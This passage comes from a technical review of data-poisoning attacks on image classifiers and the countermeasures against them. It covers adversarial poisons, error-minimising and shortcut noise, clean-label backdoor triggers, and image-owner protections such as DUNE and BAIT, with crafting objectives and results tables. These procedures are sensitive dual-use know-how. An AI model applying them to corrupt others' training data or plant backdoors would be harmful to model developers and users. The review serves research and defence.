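Mouton and colleagues also tested how well the features hold up under non-adversarial changes such as blur, noise and JPEG compression. The accuracy of networks trained only on the relabelled images fell to just above chance on most datasets. Ordinary networks also fell sharply, to 24.9% on the tissue slides, while adversarially trained networks scored 45.8% despite being less accurate on the unaltered slides. Mouton and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' losses to non-robust features. That is plausible, but adversarial training also exposes a network to altered pixels, which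 might help it handle noise and compression whatever features it uses.

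## Why do perturbed images with their true labels spoil training?

If a network can learn something true about frogs from a perturbed photograph of a cat labelled "frog", it should learn something false from the same photograph labelled "cat". Fowl and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image once and kept the true labels. New ResNet-18 networks trained on these images classified only 6.3% of unperturbed test images correctly, compared with 94.6% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing.

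### The two-level problem

The poisoner wants perturbations that give a future model a high loss on ordinary images:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta(\delta), x, y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The right-hand part describes the victim, who trains weights $\theta(\delta)$ on the perturbed images in the usual way. The left-hand part scores those weights on unperturbed images. Every perturbation affects the final weights through the whole training run, so one exact gradient step on $\delta$ would require backpropagating through all of the roughly 39,000 weight updates (100 epochs with minibatches of 128).

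Earlier methods approximated this. One of them, DeepConfuse, trains a second network to produce the perturbations, which takes five to seven days on a graphics processor even for simple datasets. Another, the neural tangent generalization attack, replaces the victim with an infinitely wide network. A formula gives that network's predictions after training, so the poisoner can take gradients without running the training. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) survey this attack in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*.

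Fowl and colleagues dropped the victim from the problem altogether. With $\theta^*$ for the frozen weights of their crafting model, they solved

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_i L(\theta^*, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

This is the ordinary untargeted attack, and it isn't obvious that it should work here. The new objective raises the loss of a finished model on perturbed images, while the poisoner wants to raise the loss of a future model on clean ones. Yet it did better than the methods that approximate the original problem. Fowl and colleagues compared several of them on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 8/255 and a ResNet-18 as the victim:

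| Perturbation of the training images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85% |
| Untargeted PGD, 250 steps | 6.25% |

Gradient alignment chooses perturbations whose training gradients point in a direction that reduces accuracy on clean images. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced error-minimising noise, which makes each training image easier to classify and was the strongest of the earlier methods.

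### Targeting and the number of classes

On CIFAR-10, choosing a target class makes little difference at the full budget, where class-targeted poisons left 7.3%. At 4/255 it helps more, with 23.8% for class-targeted poisons and 40.1% for untargeted ones. On ImageNet the difference is enormous:

| ImageNet training images | Clean accuracy, ε = 4/255 | Clean accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 45.07% | 36.63% |
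| Class-targeted | 3.57% | 1.45% |

The same network reached 66.56% with unperturbed training images.

Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks do worse because they push images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes towards relatively few wrong classes. Suppose an attack pushes images of 20 dog breeds towards one other breed. The new network can then learn from the added patterns only that the label is one of those 20, and it still has to use the visible content to choose between them. With a fixed permutation, each class receives the patterns of its own wrong class, so the patterns alone identify the label. On CIFAR-10, each image has only nine wrong classes, and an untargeted attack can spread the images over them fairly well.

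### Another class's features under the wrong name

Fowl and colleagues explain this using the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. An attack that pushes a cat picture towards "frog" adds patterns that networks associate with frogs. Since the picture keeps its "cat" label, the new network learns to associate these patterns with cats, and it later classifies ordinary frogs as cats.

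The earlier example with two measurements shows how faint patterns can outweigh the visible content. The attack lowers the average of class +1 from 2 to 1.95 on the large measurement and from 0.2 to −0.30 on the faint one, so the faint measurement's average now has the wrong sign.

If the labels stay the same, the best linear classifier for the poisoned data has weights of 1.95 and −30. It gets over 99.9% of the poisoned data right. But on clean data, the average member of class +1 scores 1.95 × 2 − 30 × 0.2 = −2.1, so the classifier puts it in class −1. Its accuracy on clean data is about 28%, compared with 50% from guessing.

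Adversarial training also uses true labels, but it does not fail this way because it recomputes the perturbations as the model changes instead of using a fixed set. In the same example, once the model gives the faint measurement a large negative weight, the next attack uses that weight and pushes the measurement up instead of down. The measurement's average in class +1 becomes 0.70, so the negative weight now raises the loss and training shrinks that weight.

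Several results support this explanation. Networks trained on the perturbed images fitted them almost perfectly, with ResNet-18 reaching 99.99% training accuracy, so the perturbations did not prevent learning. However, ResNet-18 correctly classified only 6.2% of the unperturbed versions of the same images. Its accuracy fell below chance because its errors were systematic. When the attack had pushed images of dogs towards "cat", the network trained on those images classified ordinary cats as dogs.

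The damage comes from how perturbed images are paired with labels, not from the images being too unlike real photographs for anything learned from them to carry over. Fowl and colleagues tested this with the poisons that had left clean accuracy at 6.25%. They replaced each true label with the crafting model's prediction for the perturbed image and trained again, and clean accuracy rose to 78.98%. The pixels were the same in both runs, so the pairing with labels must have caused the damage. They also point to the result for random noise, which did little harm, but this is less convincing because random noise changes a network's internal activity much less than an attack does.

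Some of that recovery could come from the labels, which carry information about the crafting model whatever the pictures show, as Wallace had argued about the relabelled sets of Ilyas and colleagues. To test this, Fowl and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 crafting model label photographs of house numbers, then trained new networks on them. These networks scored between 30% and 41% on CIFAR-10, well above guessing. The labels evidently carry a fair amount of information by themselves, but the same five network designs scored much higher, between 74% and 79%, when trained on the relabelled poisons.

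Another test removed every photograph of a cat from a relabelled, class-targeted set. The images labelled "cat" were airplane photographs with cat patterns, and a network trained on this set could still recognise ordinary cats. It failed on frogs, because the missing cat photographs had been the only images labelled "frog". It tended to call frogs trucks, the label that frog photographs had in this set. The network had therefore learned from the visible content as well as from the perturbations.

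### Twenty steps or 250?

Huang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion earlier in 2021. They also perturbed CIFAR-10 against a trained ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255, using 20 steps of PGD, and found that new networks still learned well from the images. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) attributes the difference to the number of steps.

Fowl and colleagues' results partly support this, since their poisons were weaker when made with fewer steps. They did not try 20 steps, but halving the number from 100 to 50 multiplied clean accuracy by about 1.7, to 16.5%. If each halving had the same effect, accuracy would be roughly 33% at 20 steps. Even poisons made with one-step FGSM lowered accuracy to 76.4%. So 20-step poisons should have done considerable damage, and the number of steps alone doesn't seem to explain why they did so little.

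More steps probably help because an attack can fool the crafting model within a few steps, and later steps can then add stronger patterns of the wrong class, which another network is more likely to learn. The choice of loss matters for a similar reason, since an attack that is good at fooling a finished model does not necessarily make an effective poison. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy loss with the one from the Carlini–Wagner attack, a well-known method for fooling finished models, models trained on the poisons still reached 48.4% accuracy.

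Augmentation inside the attack probably didn't cause the disagreement, since it made little difference when Fowl and colleagues tested it. Target labels can't explain the disagreement either, because the 6.3% comes from untargeted poisons.

The starting point may matter more, because it affects which wrong class an untargeted attack moves each image towards. Huang and colleagues could have had a much weaker set of perturbed images than the one Fowl and colleagues reported results for.

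The victim's training also affects the result. Liu and colleagues trained on class-targeted poisons and got a clean accuracy of 19.1% with ordinary cropping and flipping, but 35.9% without. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reports 8.0% for the same kind of poison. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues trained for 60 epochs and Fowl and colleagues for 100, with different learning-rate schedules.

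The most likely explanation is therefore too few steps combined with an unfavourable starting point. Running the procedure of Fowl and colleagues with 20 steps from several starting points would settle the question. In any case, the 2021 finding that adversarial perturbations do not spoil training holds only for the set-up that produced it.

Huang and colleagues also tried class-wise noise, which gives every image of a class the same perturbation, and this did spoil training. Clean accuracy never rose above 50% with class-wise adversarial noise, and even class-wise random noise stopped the network from learning anything useful after about epoch 15. Random noise that differs from image to image is nearly harmless, so a perturbation may do damage simply because it predicts the label, even if it doesn't resemble any real class.

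### Noise that lowers the loss

Error-minimising noise uses the PGD update with a minus sign and the *true* label, so each step makes the image easier to classify. Huang and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

This procedure chooses perturbations that minimize the training loss, whereas adversarial training chooses ones that maximize it. The procedure starts with a network with random weights and alternates between updating the weights and updating the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, it updates the weights on 10 minibatches, then takes 20 PGD steps on every image, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. It stops when the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. The weight updates have to be few because a network trained for longer would learn from the images themselves.

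Networks trained on the resulting images had clean accuracies of 19% to 29%, depending on the architecture, with ResNet-18 at 19.93%. The class-wise version resulted in a clean accuracy of 16.42%. Making a separate perturbation for each image took about 60% as much computation as training a model, and much less than a 250-step attack.

Huang and colleagues explain that the noise brings the training loss close to zero, so the network finds "nothing" to learn. But the loss is  this low only for the network used to make the noise. A new network trained on the perturbed images starts from random weights, for which the loss is still high, and has to learn something to lower it. The link between noise and label is apparently the easiest thing to learn. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking perturbations from training images and adding them at random to other images. Networks trained on error-minimising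 noise often predicted the perturbation's label instead of the image's.

Adversarial poisons and error-minimising noise both ruin clean accuracy, but they leave very different networks behind. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze all of a poisoned network except its last layer and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. They repeated this with the weights saved after each epoch and reported the best result:

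| Source of the frozen layers | Clean accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising noise, one per image | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising noise, one per class | 34.09% |
| Class-targeted adversarial poisons | 69.99% |

The network trained on error-minimising noise learned features hardly more useful than those of an untrained network. The one trained on adversarial poisons learned many useful features, which kept improving during training even as its clean accuracy fell. This fits the explanation of Fowl and colleagues well. The network had linked useful features to the wrong classes, and retraining the last layer could correct those links.

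### Are the perturbations shortcuts?

Methods with opposite objectives produce similar damage, which suggests that they have something in common. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the perturbations all act as shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in real use. For example, a network may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach.

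To test this, they discarded the pictures and kept only the perturbations, each with the label of its image. They then trained simple classifiers on these and measured how well they fitted:

| Training data | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial, untargeted | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 100.0% | 100.0% |

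The perturbations are almost linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can sort nearly all of them into the right classes. This would be very unlikely to happen by chance with 50,000 perturbations of 3,072 values each. Yu and colleagues also found it when they crafted perturbations using models without ReLUs, so it does not depend on ReLUs.

To test whether linear separability is enough to spoil training, they next made noise from random numbers, without using the images or any crafting model. Their program gives each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube and draws random points around that corner, one for each image. It then enlarges each number into a square patch of 8 × 8 pixels and scales the result down to an ℓ2 size of at most 1.30, about three quarters of the largest ℓ2 size that a budget of 8/255 allows.

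This took under three seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with over an hour on a GPU for adversarial poisons. ResNet-18 networks trained on the result were 13.5% accurate on clean images. They relied almost entirely on the noise, even though it was faint and unrelated to any real object, and the original photographs contained all the information a network would normally learn from.

Yu and colleagues' own ablation contradicts a literal reading of their conclusion that linear separability is sufficient for a poison to work. When they gave each pixel its own random value instead of using patches, networks trained with cropping and flipping kept a high clean accuracy. The noise has to predict the label even after augmentation. Patches probably do this because a shift of a few pixels leaves most of each patch overlapping its old position.

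The perturbations don't need to be linearly separable either. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues examined autoregressive noise, in which a class-specific rule determines each pixel value from its neighbours. The values differ between images, so a linear classifier that weights each pixel separately can't find the rule. It fitted only 39.6% of the perturbations, compared with 53.9% of clean images. Yet networks trained on images with this noise were only 13.8% accurate on clean images. A small convolutional network can separate the perturbations because its filters compare neighbouring pixels throughout the image.

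A looser version of the shortcut account is consistent with both results. To spoil training, the perturbation must contain a pattern that predicts the label, withstands augmentation, and is easier for the victim's network to learn than the objects in the photographs. Which patterns are easy to learn depends on the network, so linear separability is a useful sign of an easy pattern but does not define one.

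This account is compatible with that of Fowl and colleagues, in whose poisons the shortcut consists of another class's real features. A meaningless shortcut should leave a network at chance accuracy, about 10%, while real features learned under the wrong label should make it consistently wrong and push accuracy below that. The two 2021 results fall on the expected sides of 10%, at 13.5% for synthetic noise and 6.3% for adversarial poisons. The relabelling test also depends on real features, since a network couldn't learn about frogs from random patches, however they were labelled.

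### Do poisons make networks more linear?

In 2026, Liu and colleagues extended the shortcut idea by computing the perturbations using only a linear classifier trained on the clean images. They aimed for perturbations from which the classifier could predict the label alone, while the altered images gave it little information about the class. The whole process took 41 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with about 11 hours for class-targeted adversarial poisons. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached 12.8% accuracy on clean images.

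That result is further evidence that a poisoner doesn't need a deep model to craft the poison. Liu and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that poisons in general work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones, which reduces their capacity to learn complex features.

To test this, they trained networks on data that was half perturbed and half clean, then compared how much accuracy these networks and networks trained only on clean data lost under FGSM. FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear, so they treated a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of a more linear network. With an attack of 1/255, the drop was larger for all eight kinds of poison they tested, by 9.6 to 25.4 percentage points.

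Vulnerability to FGSM is a poor measure of linearity, though. In the example with two measurements, every classifier is exactly linear, but those that give the faint measurement more weight are much easier to fool. The poisons may just teach networks to depend on faint patterns, which the other accounts already predict. Gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion used to study single-step training, would measure linearity more directly.

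The networks in this test had also not been spoiled. With Liu and colleagues' own poison in half of the training data, clean accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 87.7% for the clean comparison data. Autoregressive noise is another difficulty for the claim that poisons work by making networks linear, because it caused one of the largest extra falls at 1/255 (25.2 points) although a linear classifier can barely use it to tell classes apart. That claim is therefore still a hypothesis, but there is strong evidence that networks learn the perturbations.

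### Backdoors with true labels

Perturbations can also make a network depend on a mark added to its training images. The mark then works as a backdoor trigger, usually without reducing accuracy on ordinary images. Turner and colleagues used adversarial perturbations to strengthen clean-label backdoors, which leave the training labels correct. Huang and colleagues found a related effect when they used class-wise noise itself as the trigger. With adversarial noise on 20% of the training images, the trigger worked more than 75% of the time, while random and error-minimising noise had to be on at least 80% of the images to work about as well. Huang's team suggests that adversarial noise makes an image harder to classify from its content, so the network learns more from the noise.

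## Can perturbation keep images from being used for training?

Perturbing images before publication can defeat a trainer who uses the scraped copies as they are, but nearly every published method fails against at least one known countermeasure. A classifier trained on the perturbed copies learns the perturbations instead of the pictures, so it fails on ordinary images. Fowl and colleagues' method suits large owners of images, such as social media companies, because crafting the perturbations requires a model trained on clean images, which a single user rarely has.

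A test on face recognition used WebFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by person. Only the photographs of the people to be protected were perturbed, using a class-targeted attack with a budget of 8/255. A network trained on the mixed collection recognised the protected people 8% of the time, compared with 86% when nothing was perturbed and 16% with the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues.

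The conditions favoured the protector because the model used to craft the perturbations had been trained on WebFace and the trainer took no countermeasures. The test also treats each person as a class that the network has to learn, whereas a recognition service can use an already trained network to compare a new photograph with stored ones. The perturbation then has to fool that trained network, which is an evasion attack rather than a way to disrupt training.

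### When only some of the images are perturbed

A trainer may have older copies of the images or a second source. Fowl and colleagues therefore mixed clean and perturbed images in different proportions, and compared the results with training on the clean ones alone:

| Share of clean images | CIFAR-10, clean images only | CIFAR-10, both | ImageNet, clean images only | ImageNet, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
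| 10% | 82.3% | 85.3% | 45.2% | 47.8% |
| 20% | 87.9% | 88.2% | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 92.2% | 62.8% | 61.2% |
| 80% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 64.7% | 64.0% |

Perturbation ruins a model only if it covers almost all the training data. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85% when 5,000 of the 50,000 training images were clean, compared with about 6% when none were. Fowl and colleagues make the more modest claim that training on the perturbed images is no better than discarding them.

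That is accurate at 20% and above. At 10%, the perturbed images still raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet. Clean versions would have raised it by 12.3 and 21.4 points, so the perturbations removed about three quarters of the gain on CIFAR-10 and seven eighths on ImageNet.

A user who perturbs a few photographs therefore can't spoil a model trained on millions of others, but the model may learn little from the perturbed ones. That would be enough to protect the user from face recognition if few unperturbed photographs of them are online. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that even a small share of clean photographs could undo much of the protection, although that experiment mixed whole datasets rather than one person's photographs.

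### Adversarial training

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) argued in *Better Safe Than Sorry* that a trainer can recover the lost accuracy with adversarial training. Suppose the owner publishes $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is within the budget $\varepsilon$. Adversarial training looks for the worst further change $\delta'$ within its own budget. If that budget is also $\varepsilon$, one permitted choice is $\delta' = -\delta$, which restores the original image. Therefore

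$$L(\theta, x, y) \;\leq\; \max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta + \delta', y)$$

A network with a low worst-case loss on the published images must also have a low loss on the originals, which the trainer never sees. This holds for any perturbation within the budget, however the owner made it, but it is useful only if training can lower the worst-case loss.

Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on class-targeted poisons from 7.3% to 83.0%. This is still well below the 94.6% reached with clean data, and each epoch of adversarial training takes several times the usual computation. The loss of accuracy is larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 that fell from 76.1% to 47.9% under adversarial training on clean images.

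Their other countermeasures restored much less accuracy. Differentially private training, which limits the size of the gradients and adds noise to them, reached 24.6%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reached 15.9%, and smoothing the images reached 11.9%. Adding random noise of the same size as the perturbations left accuracy at 6.6%.

Fu, He and colleagues (2022) replied with *Robust Unlearnable Examples*. Their noise solves a problem with three levels:

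$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\delta_u} \max_{\delta_a} L(\theta, x + \delta_u + \delta_a, y)\right]$$

The owner chooses $\delta_u$ so that the image remains easy to classify even after an attack adds $\delta_a$ to make it harder. A model adversarially trained on such images should then learn little from them, just as a model trained in the ordinary way learns little from images with the simpler error-minimising noise.

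The gain was modest in a later comparison, *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained on images with ordinary error-minimising noise reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for the robust version. VGG19 reached 65.6% and 63.5%. With stable error-minimising noise, a 2024 refinement, the ResNet-18 reached only 32.4% but VGG19 reached 65.0%, so the protection depended heavily on which network the trainer chose.

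### Compressing, recolouring and purifying the images

Adversarial training changes how the network learns, but a trainer can also try to remove the perturbations before training. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) proposes doing this with ordinary image processing.

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the amount of each pattern, with the most rounding for the fine ones. A faint, fine-grained perturbation can disappear in the rounding. Greyscale conversion replaces the three colour values of each pixel with one brightness value, roughly 0.30 times red plus 0.59 times green plus 0.11 times blue. If a perturbation raises red by 8 levels and lowers green by 4, brightness changes by less than a tenth of a level.

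In diffusion purification, the trainer adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, and a diffusion model then removes the noise, leaving an image close to the original. This requires a diffusion model trained on clean images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggested a simpler filter, which fits a linear classifier to the perturbed images and then removes from every image the directions that the classifier uses.

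Wang and colleagues tested all of these with a ResNet-18. The first column of figures concerns the PGD-made perturbations of Fowl and colleagues:

| Countermeasure | PGD-made | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 18.3% | 25.8% |
| Adversarial training | 82.8% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| JPEG compression | 81.3% | 78.9% | 81.0% |
| Greyscale | 21.0% | 89.1% | 66.2% |
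| Removing linear directions | 46.4% | 64.4% | 30.2% |
| Diffusion purification | 86.3% | 82.1% | 82.1% |

The PGD-made set looks weaker here than in the original paper, where accuracy without countermeasures was 6% to 7%. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, got 29.9% from their version, similar to the result here. The difference matters less for the rows with the strongest countermeasures. Adversarial training brought accuracy to about 83% both here and in Fowl and colleagues' tests.

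Converting images to greyscale works almost perfectly against error-minimising noise but not at all against perturbations made with PGD. Wang and colleagues explain that greyscale counters coarse patterns, while JPEG compression and adversarial training counter fine ones. A trainer who doesn't know which method the owner used can try several countermeasures and keep the one that does best on a few hundred clean, labelled images, so the owner's perturbations have to withstand every countermeasure the trainer might try.

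But compression can also lower a model's accuracy. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of a pretrained network fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 84.1% to 74.0% when the images were compressed at JPEG quality 10, the strongest setting tested.

### Augmentation that searches for the weak point

Ordinary cropping and flipping don't stop these perturbations from working, because the owner can allow for them when perturbing the images. In 2023, Qin, Gao and colleagues introduced UEraser, which instead chooses augmentations that give the network a high loss. For the first part of training, it makes several versions of each image using random combinations of three strong augmentations, such as swapping the colour channels, and trains on the version with the highest loss. An image has a low loss if the shortcut created by its perturbation still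 works, so the shortcut has probably broken in the version with the highest loss.

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tested UEraser on six kinds of perturbation, using the search for the first 50 of 200 epochs. A ResNet-18 reached 88.4% accuracy on PGD-made perturbations, the best result for that kind in any of these comparisons, and between 83.9% and 90.2% on the other five. The same training on clean images gave 91.9%, so the method reduces accuracy only slightly. It does take longer, since ordinary training on CIFAR-10 can finish in far fewer epochs.

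Dang and colleagues' own method replaces the random search with gradients. They first train a network on the perturbed images until it relies on the shortcut. They then adjust a mixture of up to 18 image operations to raise that network's loss, with penalties for changes that destroy the picture. The method reached 80.0% on the PGD-made set. However, their table gives the same figures for error-minimising noise, both for this method and for the random search, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

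The learned mixture also specialises in the perturbation it is tuned on. When tuned on error-minimising noise, it reached only 22.1% accuracy on autoregressive noise, where UEraser reached 89.4%. Tuning it on the neural tangent attack raised its accuracy on that attack from 55.0% to 85.9%, but UEraser reached 90.2% without any tuning.

### Stopping before the shortcut takes over

A trainer might also stop early, while the network is still learning from the pictures. Ye and colleagues tracked the weights of small networks during training on perturbed data and found that the weights first moved towards a good solution and only later moved away from it. Their experiments used a linear classifier on artificial data and a small MNIST network, with a perturbation that changes one pixel per image. This is weak evidence about photographs, but other work they cite also reports that test accuracy reaches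 a high peak and then ends lower.

To find the peak, the trainer needs clean images with correct labels. A smaller learning rate would presumably make the good phase longer and easier to catch, without changing where training ends up. With adversarial poisons, the trainer would do better to train to the end and then refit the last layer on the clean images, since Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that the features keep improving.

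### A reply in two parts

Wang and colleagues designed a perturbation, DUNE, to withstand several of these countermeasures at once. One part resembles the class-targeted poisons of Fowl and colleagues, with the same budget of 8/255 and the same shift of three classes. However, it uses only 30 steps of PGD and averages the gradients from five versions of the crafting model. The other part adds a fixed amount to each colour channel, and the amounts differ between classes. A search program chooses these amounts by trial, without gradients, using measures of visual similarity to keep the colour change inconspicuous.

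Their experiments with each part alone show why the combination helps:

| Perturbation | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Greyscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD part, one crafting model | 28.6% | 78.9% | 18.7% | 80.7% |
| Colour part, one crafting model | 32.4% | 42.5% | 70.9% | 47.3% |
| Both parts, one crafting model | 26.3% | 40.7% | 18.0% | 42.5% |
| Both parts, five crafting models | 12.5% | 24.4% | 11.9% | 31.2% |

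JPEG compression and adversarial training remove the PGD part but leave much of the colour shift, and greyscale does the reverse. Because the colour shift is added to the 8/255 perturbation, the original image can lie outside the budget of the trainer's adversarial training, in which case the inequality behind that countermeasure no longer applies. Some of DUNE's advantage may come from changing the images more than its rivals do.

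Diffusion purification still raised accuracy on DUNE's images to 57.5%. A combination aimed at DUNE raised it to 68.0% by standardising each colour channel within each image, which cancels a constant shift, and then applying JPEG compression to counter the PGD part. The same combination recovers roughly 80% accuracy on older perturbations, so DUNE is an improvement, but the network still learned enough from the photographs to classify about two thirds of the test images correctly.

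DUNE's result against UEraser, 19.6%, is probably less impressive than it looks, because a protection that withstands one version of a countermeasure may not withstand another. In the same comparison, UEraser reached only 22.8% on self-ensemble protection, a perturbation made with gradients from several saved versions of a network. Dang and colleagues reached 89.7% with UEraser on the same kind of perturbation. They trained for 200 epochs, whereas the standard schedule of Wang and colleagues had 80, which may explain part of the difference.

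### Starting from a pretrained network

So far, the results for perturbed images have come from networks that started with random weights. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned networks already trained on ImageNet, as developers often do, using several kinds of perturbed CIFAR-10 images but no PGD-made ones:

| Perturbation | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.4% | 61.8% |
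| Robust error-minimising | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| Linearly separable noise | 13.5% | 54.2% |
| Game unlearnable examples | 13.3% | 23.2% |

The pretrained network reached 84.1% accuracy with clean images, so one of the five perturbations had almost no effect on it. A pretrained network already has features that distinguish animals from vehicles, so it can use the content of the images as easily as the shortcut. Accuracy fell steadily when Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, which is good evidence that the pretrained weights are responsible for the resistance.

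The outcome is harder to predict for the perturbations of Fowl and colleagues. These resemble real features of another class, which a pretrained network may also recognise, so pretraining on ImageNet could help less.

Li and colleagues also built BAIT, a perturbation method for use against pretrained networks. It makes one perturbation per class and alternates between two steps. In the first, it trains a pretrained network on images that carry the perturbation of their own class. In the second, it puts the perturbation of class $j$ on images of another class $i$ and adjusts it until the network classifies them as $j$, so the perturbation has to override what is in the picture. BAIT starts with the wrong classes that the network rates most likely and ends with the least likely.

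A pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on BAIT's images was 14.4% accurate on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it was 20.8% accurate, compared with 55.7% when fine-tuned on clean images. Random guessing would be 1% accurate on CIFAR-100, so the network still learned a good deal.

BAIT withstood JPEG compression down to quality 20, where the trained network's accuracy was 27.5%. At quality 10, accuracy rose to 68.1%, 6 points below the result for clean images compressed the same way. Li and colleagues object that compression at this level visibly damages the images, but that matters much less to someone who only needs to train an accurate network than to someone looking at the images.

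### Guarantees

A 2025 method, provably unlearnable examples, gives the protector a limited guarantee against countermeasures nobody has tried yet. It applies random changes to the weights of a network the protector has trained, and derives an upper limit on the clean accuracy of most networks with nearby weights. The limit also applies when a trainer slightly adjusts such a network to recover its accuracy.

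The guarantee doesn't cover networks whose weights end up far away, for instance because the trainer started from ImageNet weights or compressed the images first. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes the method as white-box, which in its scheme means that the protector has access to the model they want to defeat. An owner who publishes photographs on the open internet has no such access, so the guarantee is mathematically valid but rarely applies in practice.

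### Published images cannot be changed

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. Once the owner publishes a perturbed photograph, the perturbation is fixed, but anyone who has saved a copy can wait for better training methods and try again. The owner can protect new photographs with a newer kind of perturbation, but can't add it to copies that have already been scraped.

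The record since then can be checked against this argument. Each row below gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any countermeasure and with one that researchers published later. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the last from Li and colleagues:

| Perturbation | Later countermeasure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, 2021 | JPEG, 2023 | 18.3% | 78.9% |
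| PGD-made, 2021 | Diffusion purification, 2024 | 31.4% | 86.3% |
| Robust error-minimising, 2022 | JPEG, 2023 | 25.8% | 81.0% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples, 2023 | ImageNet start, 2026 | 10.7% | 82.7% |

An owner who relied on any of these perturbations when it was new would have lost most of the protection within about three years. In some cases, a trainer could have overcome it immediately. JPEG compression was decades old in 2021, and developers were already fine-tuning pretrained networks, although researchers only later tested these methods on perturbed images. BAIT was already vulnerable to strong JPEG compression when it was published in 2026.

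Zhang and colleagues reach a similar view. They note that the protector cannot optimise the perturbation again after release, and that claims of protection most often fail when tested against a trainer who knows about the method. They also find that most protective perturbations have still not been tested this way, and that evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce.

The argument is strongest for images that stay sensitive for a long time, such as faces. It is weaker when a delay is useful, for example to a company that wants to keep this year's product photographs out of a competitor's next model. Most countermeasures also leave accuracy some 6 to 15 points below the 94.6% reached with clean data, and several need extra computation or clean images. A trainer may instead detect perturbed images and drop them, which is what the owner wanted. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how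 much additional data and computation a trainer needs, instead of asking whether a perturbation makes learning impossible. By that standard, perturbation offers some protection, but only while other data is easier to get.

### Other uses of the same images

A trainer may also want the images for something other than classification. Ye and colleagues tested this case on Taskonomy, a collection of photographs labelled for many tasks. They trained one network on four tasks at once: naming the type of scene, finding distinctive points, estimating depth and dividing the image into regions. The perturbations included error-minimising noise, autoregressive noise and one-pixel changes, all of which spoil ordinary classifiers.

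Performance stayed close to that of a network trained on clean images, with differences about as large as those caused by random noise. A pattern that reveals an image's class contains no information about how far away each part of the scene is, so a network that estimates depth has to use the picture itself. Even scene classification kept working. Ye and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the tasks, which pull the same weights in different directions. Another possibility is that the other tasks teach the shared layers real features, which then help with classification as pretraining does.

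They used a small version of Taskonomy, so larger tests could still find some damage. DUNE does some harm outside classification. Wang and colleagues trained a system on the Flickr8K collection to match photographs with captions. When the training images were clean, the right caption was among the first ten results for 22.7% of photographs. With DUNE's perturbations, this fell to 13.9%. When the system searched for photographs by caption, the figure fell only from 18.5% to 16.7%.

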